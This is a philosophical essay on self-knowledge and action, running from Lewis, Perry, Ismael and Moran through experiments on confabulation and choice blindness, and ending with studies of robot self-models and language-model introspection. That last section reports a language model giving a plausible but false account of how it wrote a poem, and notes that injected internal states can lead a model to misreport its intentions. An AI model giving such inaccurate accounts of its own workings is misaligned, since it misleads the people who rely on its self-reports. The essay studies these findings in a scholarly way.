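In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) asked what someone who knew every objective fact would still lack. He imagined two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every true proposition about their world, but neither knows which god he is.

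Lewis took a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Learning a true proposition means ruling out the worlds in which it is false. The gods have ruled out every world but their own, so they have no propositions left to learn. Yet the manna god would learn something if he discovered that he lives on the tallest mountain. This can't be a fact about which world is actual, because both gods live in the same one.

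Lewis concluded that to believe something is, in general, to ascribe a property to oneself. If I believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone, I ascribe to myself the property of living in a world where it does. The inhabitants of a world either all have that property or all lack it. But I can also ascribe to myself the property of living on the tallest mountain, which some inhabitants of a world have and others don't. The gods lack beliefs of this second sort.

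Such gods may not be possible, because if the manna god decides to raise his left arm, and knows that only one of the two will raise his left arm, he can apparently work out which one he is. Lewis suggested that the gods might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from. Presumably they would also have to be unable to tell which god's thoughts and movements were their own. Robert Stalnaker objected that they don't know every proposition, because another possible world might be exactly like theirs except that the two have swapped places. His objection requires worlds that differ only in which god is which. Even if there are such worlds, a description of what each god is like and does would fit both worlds, so neither god could learn from it which one he was.

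### What a complete description would leave out

Suppose a computer stored a complete description of Anna. If Anna read it without thinking "this is about me," she would take it to be about some woman. More detail wouldn't help. The file could record that the woman believes she is Anna and is reading a file about herself, but Anna would still have to know that she herself was that woman.

In practice she could easily find out. The file might record that the woman has just dropped her pen, and Anna would notice that she had just dropped hers. Lewis explained in the same way how Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, could discover who and where he was. Reading his own biography wouldn't be enough, but he could combine it with what he learns about *his* situation by seeing the shelves in front of him. Anna needs only a little first-person knowledge to use a great deal of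 objective knowledge, but she can't do without it, however much objective knowledge she has.

This limit is quite different from Kant's. Even if the gods knew what each of them is in himself, neither would know which of the two he was. When the manna god finds out which god he is, he doesn't discover a hidden feature of his nature, since both gods already knew everything about the god on the tallest mountain.

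A first-person thought can also lead to action when the agent knows very little else about herself. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, retells a story by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda about a soldier who performs heroic deeds, then is injured and loses his memory. If he later reads about the hero in a newspaper, he won't ask for the hero's medal. But if he thinks "I'm thirsty" and sees a glass of water, he can reach for it without knowing his name. In the supermarket, Perry needed only the thought that he was making a mess, the wish not to make one, and some idea of what to do about it.

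### Is "I" really essential?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever denied in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that first-person thought has any special role in action. They argued that Perry's cases are ordinary examples of not realising that two things are the same. For example, Anna may want to thank the landlord but walk past him on the stairs because she doesn't know that he is the landlord. When she learns that he is, she turns round, so a new belief that isn't about herself has changed what she does.

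The comparison is correct but incomplete. Learning that the man on the stairs is the landlord helps Anna only because she can already tell where he is in relation to her. And in Perry's case, however many identities we add between names and descriptions, they explain why he stops only if one of them connects to "I".

Cappelen and Dever also gave explanations of action that contain no first-person thoughts. Anna believes that a lamp is about to fall on Anna, she wants Anna not to be hurt, and she steps aside. If someone objects that she must also believe that she is Anna, Cappelen and Dever can answer that no explanation mentions everything an action needs, such as the fact that her legs work. An agent has a stock of things she can do, and she does the one that her beliefs and desires support. Since she can only perform her own actions, she doesn't need a thought about whose they are.

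To test this, suppose a list on the fridge says that Anna will carry the sofa and Tom will drive the van. Both read it, agree with it, and want everyone to follow it, and both can do either job. They have the same beliefs about Anna and Tom, but they should do different things. Cappelen and Dever can say that Anna goes to the sofa because "Anna carries the sofa" is an action she can perform, and "Tom drives the van" is not. But if both had forgotten their names, they would still have those abilities but wouldn't know which job to start. Something in Anna has to connect the name on the list with the body she moves.

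Ruth Millikan had argued in 1990 that an inner name could make this connection if it was linked to the agent's own behaviour in the right way, and that the name needn't work like the word "I". That may be true, but then the name has the function that Perry gave to "I". The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the connection has to be a special kind of thought.

Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replied that he had never claimed it was. He had meant that an indexical may be essential for *conveying* something. Jane tells her office-mate Fred that her meeting starts at noon. She then looks at her watch, says "It starts now", and runs off. Both remarks refer to the same time, but only the second tells Fred why she is running. It doesn't follow that Jane has a word for "now" in her head. In Perry's view, many readers took him to be making a claim about inner words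 because his stories were so engaging that they thought they already knew his point. (His 1979 paper does, however, say that belief states are crucial for explaining action, so readers had some reason to think he was writing about more than conversation.)

### Acting with no representation of oneself

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry had already described beliefs that depend on the believer's position without representing it. He imagined a place called Z-land, whose people never travel or talk to outsiders. Their weather reports just say "rain today, sun tomorrow". The reports are about Z-land because its weather makes them true or false, but nobody has to mention Z-land. A Z-lander who hears "rain" picks up an umbrella, and this is the right response because the only weather reports Z-landers hear are about Z-land.

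Much of what we do works like this. When Perry sees a full mug of beer in front of him, he stretches out his arm and drinks. His eyes show him where the mug is *in relation to him*, and his arm moves in relation to him too, so he needs no inner "I" to connect them. Anyone with similar arms could drink a different beer with the same movement. Perry points out that this is efficient, because one evolved design can work for millions of animals in different places. A cat that jumps off a hot stove doesn't need to work out whose paws are burning, because the paws it feels burning are the ones it moves.

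The arrangement stops working when the Z-landers start to travel, and Ismael extends the story to show what they would then need. First they add "here" to their reports, so that they don't contradict a visitor who says it is dry. But "here" is not much use for storing information, since two uses of it can look the same from the inside but refer to different places. To plan a journey, they need an idea of Z-land as one place among others, and a way to tell whether they are in it.

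Agents have a similar need when they get information about themselves in the same way as information about others. Anna feels only her own hunger, so she can simply eat. But a name on a list, a reflection in a mirror or a trail of sugar on the floor could belong to anyone, so she has to recognise that the information is about her before she can use it. This also explains why Perry could steer his cart through the supermarket without thinking about himself, and ran into trouble only when he came across evidence about himself that looked like evidence about a stranger.

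### The red dot on the map

Ismael's *The Situated Self* (2007) gives an account of agents that do represent themselves. A creature with a mind has many loops that turn what it senses into movement. In humans, one further loop combines information from the different senses into a single model of the world. The agent can treat its own situation as something that might vary, state its goals, and compare ways of reaching them. In *Précis of The Situated Self*, Ismael (2011) compares this to the navigational crew on a ship. The crew decides where the ship will go but doesn't run the engine, and you would learn little about how the engine works from the minutes of the crew's meetings.

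To use the model, the agent has to find itself in it. On a shopping centre map, a red dot marked "you are here" is enough. The agent's first-person thoughts are like that dot, except that the agent has to keep updating them as things change.

The dot avoids Royce's endless series of maps because a map for finding one's way only has to mark its own position. In the same way, Anna can include herself in her plan for the morning as someone on the stairs who is tired and has promised to stay until two. She doesn't need to include a copy of the plan or of her brain.

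An agent also has to read the dot correctly, though. In *Abusing One's Position*, Huw Price (2012) remembers a couple at an American airport who found a red dot in the key *beside* the map and concluded that they were not on the map. The review of Ismael's *The Situated Self* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a related point, that knowing where I am on a map doesn't tell me which way I am facing or how far away things are. It also objects that if a mental dot counts as "me" because of how it makes me move, given what I want, then my desires must already have definite contents, and Ismael doesn't say enough about how they get them. These objections show that an agent needs more than a dot, but not that it needs a complete description of itself.

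Ismael also uses the account to explain why "I" seems so simple. In her view, we learn to attach "I" to all our thoughts and impressions, and to treat each "I" as referring to the same thing as the last. We don't need to know what a self is, or to check that we still have the same one, as we might check whether it is still the same day. She concludes that we don't need to posit an inner substance that has our thoughts, and that "I" is only a standpoint. This is plausible as a claim about what the explanation requires, but it doesn't prove that there is no such substance, for the reason Kant gave against the rationalists.

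### Making up one's mind

Anna's model of her situation includes what she believes and intends. Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that she usually doesn't have to look inward to find these out. As Khurana summarises the argument, I have privileged access to my beliefs and intentions because I determine them, not because I see them better than other people do.

If someone asks Anna whether she thinks it will rain, she looks at the sky rather than into her mind, and her answer about the weather tells her what she believes. If someone asks whether she intends to stay until two, she considers whether to stay. Once she has decided, she can say "I'm staying" without collecting evidence about herself, while her neighbour would need evidence, such as whether Anna had put her coat on. Moran called answering as Anna does "avowing" a belief or intention, as opposed to merely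 attributing it to oneself.

This explains how Anna can have authority about her own mind and still be ignorant of so much about herself. It also fits Anscombe's shopping list, since Anna knows her intention by forming it, not by keeping a record of it. But the account has limits even for beliefs. If thinking about a question gives Anna a new belief, she learns from her answer what she thinks now, not what she thought a minute ago. She also doesn't reconsider the evidence each time she says where she was born. Moran's view is more convincing if it means that her beliefs are open to her reasons, not that she makes up her mind again whenever someone asks.

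Anna can't make up her mind to have a headache, either. In *Two Kinds of Self-Knowledge* (2009), Matthew Boyle agreed that Moran's account doesn't explain how we know our sensations, but replied that this is only an objection if we must know all our states in the same way. Boyle instead followed Kant, for whom we know what we think and judge through apperception, as active beings, and what we sense through inner sense, as passive ones. He held that the active kind is more fundamental, because without it we would have no self-knowledge at all. Khurana objects that, for Kant, neither kind amounts to knowledge without the other. On Boyle's account, Anna knows of her headache through inner sense and doesn't need to watch her behaviour to find out that she has one.

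For many other facts about herself, Anna does need to watch her behaviour or ask someone who has. A decision can't settle how long her temper usually lasts, whether she is generous, or whether she will still be there at two. The same is true of some of her beliefs. If she considers whether people who ask for help are lazy, she may sincerely answer no, yet her sighs and remarks may convince her neighbour that she believes they are. If Anna came to accept the neighbour's evidence, she would know about the belief much as the neighbour does, but she still couldn't avow it, because she thinks it is false.

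Her reasons for acting are partly up to her in Moran's sense. When she says that she is staying because she promised, she is both reporting a fact about herself and treating the promise as a good enough reason to stay. But whether the promise actually keeps her there is a question about causes, and psychologists have found that people often answer such questions wrongly.

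## From 1977: experiments on agents that act with partial or false self-knowledge

Psychologists can test people's explanations of their own actions by secretly changing a possible cause. If the change affects what people do but they don't mention it, their explanations are at least incomplete.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described many such experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In the most famous one, they pretended to run a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

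In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered some apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

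Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often just pick a plausible cause. If someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may be relying on a general belief about why people enjoy parties, and his only private information may be that his worst enemies stayed away.

If this is right, a stranger should be able to explain my choices about as well as I can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and rate her. The researchers varied details of the file, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each detail had affected their ratings, and other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects (1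 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about equally badly.

Critics later reanalysed these data and found evidence that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies didn't show that people could never be accurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that position is a cause of the decision process, not a part of it, so we shouldn't expect introspection to reveal it. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs one after another and liked the last one best, without knowing that she liked it *because* it was last. This is a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't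 support people's claims to know why they acted, since those are claims about causes.

The shoppers' ignorance did them no harm, because any of the four pairs would have been a sensible choice, but ignorance of what influences us can matter more in other situations. Nisbett and Wilson discuss experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Participants denied that the other people had influenced them, however the researchers put the question. Someone who doesn't know about this influence can't correct for it. Anna may have stayed partly because nobody else had come to help, and she might break a similar promise next time if a crowd of friends turned up.

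### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stockings experiment could show that position affected the group's choices, but not that any particular shopper had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, found a way to detect false reasons in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

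People noticed at once in only 13% of 354 such trials. Including everyone who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* quotes a participant who praised a woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness".

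Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 people and added an interview after one of the three switched choices. The interviewer returned the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the person relive the choice. The interviewer asked how they had chosen a face, never why, with questions such as what they had looked at first and what had happened just before they pointed. People detected the switch in 20 of 25 trials with an interview and 16 of 48 without. Only 8 of those 20 detections came as soon as the person turned the photograph over. The others came at the end of the session, when the researchers asked about the experiment and revealed the trick.

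The interview clearly helped, but we don't know how. The interviewer knew which photographs had been switched and could have given hints, although Petitmengin and colleagues recorded the interviews and say they checked for this. Participants who were interviewed also described the face they had chosen before they saw the wrong one. Without an interview, they explained their choice while looking at the wrong face, which may have interfered with their memory. Even someone who remembers which face she chose may not know why she preferred it.

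A more recent experiment suggests that some people notice the switch and don't mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested 64 people on a computer instead of with a card trick, and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet. They estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the switches they hadn't reported. Some participants said they had assumed that they pressed the wrong key, or that the switches were part of the experiment. Of the ten who never objected during the first of the two experiments, eight said afterwards that they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

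But most of this evidence comes from colour photographs with varied content, where people later identified 115 of 138 unreported switches. With faces, people identified only 20 of 68. Their pupils also widened when they saw a switched face that they neither reported nor later identified, but that doesn't show that they *knew* about the switch. People probably also suspect a computer of an error more readily than they doubt a photograph someone has just handed them. Trust does seem to matter, as *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

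Choice blindness is therefore probably real, at least for unfamiliar faces, but less common than the first results suggested. The participants had no trouble pointing at the face they preferred, but they often lost track of their choice afterwards, which can affect what people do next. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that studies have found people like a rejected option more just after being told they chose it, so a false belief about one's own preference may become slightly more accurate.

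### Do we interpret ourselves as we interpret others?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers used findings like these to support a general theory of self-knowledge, which he defended in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argued that we learn what we believe, intend and decide by interpreting evidence, as we do with other people. If Anna's neighbour sees her looking at the clock and sighing, he may conclude that she wants to leave. Anna can use the same evidence, along with her silent remark "I could be at the concert by now" and a mental image of the stage. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011) explains that, on this theory, this extra sensory information is the only difference between the two cases.

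"Opacity" has a broader meaning here than in the opacity thesis attributed to Kant, which concerns our principles and motives. Carruthers thinks all our beliefs and decisions are opaque, meaning that we have to interpret ourselves to know them. His view is closer to Nietzsche's, though Carruthers thinks we have direct access to what we perceive and imagine. In *Metacognition without introspection*, a reply to an earlier version of the theory, Langland-Hassan (2009) argued that even this exception was unnecessary, because the process Carruthers describes for understanding other people could also explain how we know our own perceptions.

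Carruthers can explain why people who invent reasons don't notice that they are doing so. If they are always interpreting themselves, a wrong interpretation should feel much like a right one. But evidence that people sometimes interpret themselves doesn't show that they always do. They might have direct access to some of their decisions and interpret themselves only when they lack it.

The best experimental reply to this kind of view is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the first, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each with nine features, such as its size and the amount of traffic nearby. Afterwards they said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much it had really mattered. The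 average correlation between the two was 0.80, compared with 0.86 in a second study of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The 147 decision scientists to whom the researchers described the test predicted an average of only 0.44 for the homes.

Morris and colleagues then showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers according to how accurately they worked out what had mattered. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, with an average correlation lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Nisbett and Bellows had made the same comparison and got the opposite result. The people who made the choices apparently knew something that the observers couldn't learn by watching.

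However, the conditions favoured self-knowledge. The researchers told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and listed all the relevant features. About half the people in the studies of homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, though the others were also accurate on average. Nobody had to detect an influence as unexpected as the position of a pair of stockings. Accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had didn't predict it.

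Carruthers can accept these results, because someone who silently says "too much traffic" thirty times has evidence about her own choices that an observer lacks. The studies show that people can have privileged access to how they choose, but not whether this access is direct or depends on interpreting inner speech. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests a way to distinguish better access from better inference. If training unrelated to the choice, such as a mindfulness meditation course, made people's reports more accurate, better inference would be a less likely explanation.

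Moran's account of self-knowledge suggests another reply. Anna knows that she intends to stay because she has just decided to, not because she has interpreted her sighs. Carruthers would answer that silently saying "I'll stay" isn't yet a decision, since it settles nothing unless it affects what she does. But if Anna usually does what she tells herself she will do, the remark helps to keep her there. Whether she knew her intention by interpreting the remark or more directly then matters less for what she does.

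### Movements people cannot describe

Some everyday actions succeed even though the agent is wrong about how they moved. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked people to draw lines straight ahead of them on a tablet. A mirror hid each person's hand and reflected the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted the line by up to 10 degrees, so a person whose hand moved straight ahead would see the line veer to one side. People moved their hands the other way so that the line looked straight. But when asked which way their hands had moved, they gave directions much closer to straight ahead than the actual movements were.

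Other experiments have found the same separation. Melvyn Goodale and colleagues asked people to point at a target and sometimes moved it while their eyes were jumping towards it. People didn't notice, but their hands went to the new position. In an experiment by Umberto Castiello and colleagues, people's hands began to correct for a target's jump more than 200 milliseconds before they became aware of it.

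In these cases the action succeeded although self-knowledge failed or came too late to help. The people with the tablet still knew, without having to watch themselves, that they were trying to draw a straight line, which is the practical knowledge Anscombe described. They were wrong only about how their arms were doing it. The tilts were also small, and people do notice larger ones. Their nervous systems must have used information about where their hands were to make the corrections, even though the people could not report that information accurately.

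Knowing how one's hand moves is still sometimes useful. A violinist with a sore wrist may have to find out how she moves her bow arm before she can change the movement. Anna doesn't need this knowledge, because she only has to get the box round the bend in the stairs.

### Knowing one's character without remembering one's life

The psychologist Stanley Klein studied people who had lost much of their memory for events but could still describe their own personalities. One of them, a student known as W.J., hit her head and temporarily forgot her first months at college. While she had amnesia, she rated how well various adjectives described her at college. She rated herself again after her memories returned, and the two sets of ratings agreed about as closely as those of students without amnesia.

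Another patient, D.B., was an elderly man who had suffered brain damage when his heart stopped. He couldn't recall anything he had ever done, yet he rated his own traits consistently on different occasions. His ratings agreed with his daughter's ratings of him about as well as other people's agreed with their children's ratings of them. Klein concluded that people store summaries of their own character separately from their memories of events, and don't need to remember the events to use the summaries. If so, Anna could know that she loses her temper quickly without remembering any time she did.

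People's summaries of their own personalities can go out of date. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, described herself as she had been before she became ill. Her family said this description fit her old personality, but that she had changed.

These are only a few cases, and the ratings are a rough measure because "accurate" mostly means that relatives agreed, and relatives may share a patient's overly flattering view of himself. The patients also show that some things people do require more than knowing their own traits. D.B. could talk about problems the world might face in the future, but he couldn't imagine what he himself might experience. A person in this condition might know that he is reliable and still be unable to plan how to keep a promise.

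### A robot that worked out its own shape

Researchers who build artificial agents can decide what information an agent starts with, and then see what it can do. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). Its control program had information about the robot's parts but not about how they fitted together. It built a self-model of the robot's body in the following way:

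1. The robot moved its joints and recorded how its body tilted.
2. The program generated several possible body plans that would explain the recordings.
3. It looked for a new movement about which these plans made different predictions.
4. The robot made that movement, and the program used the result to improve the plans.

After sixteen such movements, the program used the best plan to try out gaits in simulation before the robot attempted one. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the program revised the self-model and found a different gait, and the robot limped forward again.

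The self-model was rough, describing some limbs and joints but not the motors' wiring or the program doing the modelling, so it did not require the endless series of maps that Royce described. It was also useful because the robot's movements would reveal errors in it. Without the model, the program would have had to test many more gaits on a damaged body.

This doesn't show that every agent needs a self-model. As far as anyone knows, an insect that loses a leg can adjust its gait without representing its own body in this way. The researchers also supplied the list of parts and the goal of moving forward. And although the program represented the robot's own body, nothing in the experiment suggests that the robot had a first-person thought about it.

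### Can language models report their own states?

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can use this ability to answer questions. Its self-knowledge is difficult to test because that text is full of people describing their own minds. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's model Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. The poem rhymed properly, but Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model couldn't have done. As with the stockings, the explanation was plausible but wasn't a record of how the task had been done.

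Comșa and Shanahan proposed that a model's self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. The description of writing the poem fails this test, but they thought a report about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, could pass. When they used a low temperature and asked Gemini about it, the model pointed to its consistent and predictable answers and correctly estimated that the setting was low. The temperature had helped to cause this report by affecting the text on which the model based its estimate.

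However, anyone else who read the text could have made the same inference. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) objected in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection should give a model more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. They found that models' estimates of their own temperature did not meet this standard. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Comșa and Shanahan's standard fits Carruthers' view that people interpret themselves too. Song and colleagues' standard, which requires privileged access, is more informative for deciding whether a model has a special way of knowing itself.

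Felix Binder and colleagues had already found some evidence of such an advantage in *Looking Inward*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the answer's second letter, without first writing the answer out. They also trained a second model to predict the first, using examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better. In one comparison it was right about 49% of the time and the second model about 32%, even though the second was more capable in general. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself changed too.

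The advantage appeared only for simple questions, not when a prediction depended on a long answer. The first model may also have worked out its answer internally and then reported a feature of it, much as Anna, on Moran's account, considers the weather itself when someone asks what she believes about it. This would give the model a real advantage over an outsider, but it would require very little knowledge of its own workings.

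In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues looked for a similar advantage in 21 models and didn't find it. A model assigns a probability to every string of words, so the researchers could measure which sentences each model assigned a higher probability. They also asked each model which sentences were grammatical. Its answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Unlike Binder's models, these had not been trained to predict themselves, so the two results are compatible.

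In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models could detect changes he made to their internal activity. He first recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as "bread". He then added this pattern while the model was doing something else and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, reported and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the right strength and location. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In the successful cases, the model reported an injected thought before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text.

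Another of Lindsey's tests resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer as if the model had written it, then asked whether the model had intended the word. The model usually replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey also planted the matching concept in the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. This suggests that the model's reply depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word fitted the text. The experiment also shows that a researcher could make the model give a false account of itself.

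These tests show that some access is possible, but it was unreliable in the models of 2025, and planted concepts don't occur in normal use. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, instead trained models to report states that occur all the time. Many recent models divide each layer into parts called experts and send each word to only a few of them. Geiping asked the models which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a particular word. In one model a layer had 256 experts, so a random guess would be right one time in 256, and a reader of the text would have no obvious way to work out the answer. Models quickly learned to answer such questions and to generalise to new ones, without getting worse at other tasks.

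Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense by which people know the position of their limbs, and distinguishes it from introspection. The comparison is apt because the reported state exists whether or not the model reports it, and the researcher can check the answer. But the models learned this ability through training, so the result is little evidence about the self-reports of models without that training. A report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes, just as two clocks can agree without either reading the other if both receive the same radio signal. Geiping therefore requires that the report change when the internal state changes, even if the text stays the same. Geiping also credits Singh and colleagues (2026) with the objection that behaviour alone may never be enough to show that a model represents its own state as a state, rather than just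 responding to it.

Broader tests mostly measure how accurate models are about themselves, not how they get the information. A model could learn from its training data that models like it are bad at certain questions, just as Anna might know that people of her age overestimate their driving. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people on tasks such as judging whether an answer was correct and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. The best model scored slightly above the human averages overall, but most models did much worse than people in the areas the researchers called metacognition and self-awareness. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

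### What would a perfect score show?

Experimenters can measure whether a self-report is accurate, whether the agent has access to information that outsiders lack, and whether the agent can use the information to act. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. The women who read the job applicant's file were accurate about their ratings of intelligence, but no more accurate than outsiders. The people with the tablet used information about their hands that they couldn't report. An agent might also have excellent access to useless information, such as which expert handled the word "cat".

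None of these measures applies to the noumenal self, because each compares a report or an action with something researchers can observe or infer from observation. If a person in the study by Morris and colleagues described exactly how much each feature of a home had mattered to her, she would know something about how she makes choices, which on Kant's view belongs to her as she appears.

Language models make this easier to see, because researchers can record every step of a model's computation, which nobody can do for Anna. If a model's reports matched the whole record, its self-knowledge would be complete by any experimental standard. But on Kant's view the record would still describe only an appearance, because the recorded steps happen in time. An experiment can't show whether there is anything further to know. Anyone who concludes that there isn't, as Hegel did, needs a philosophical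 argument.
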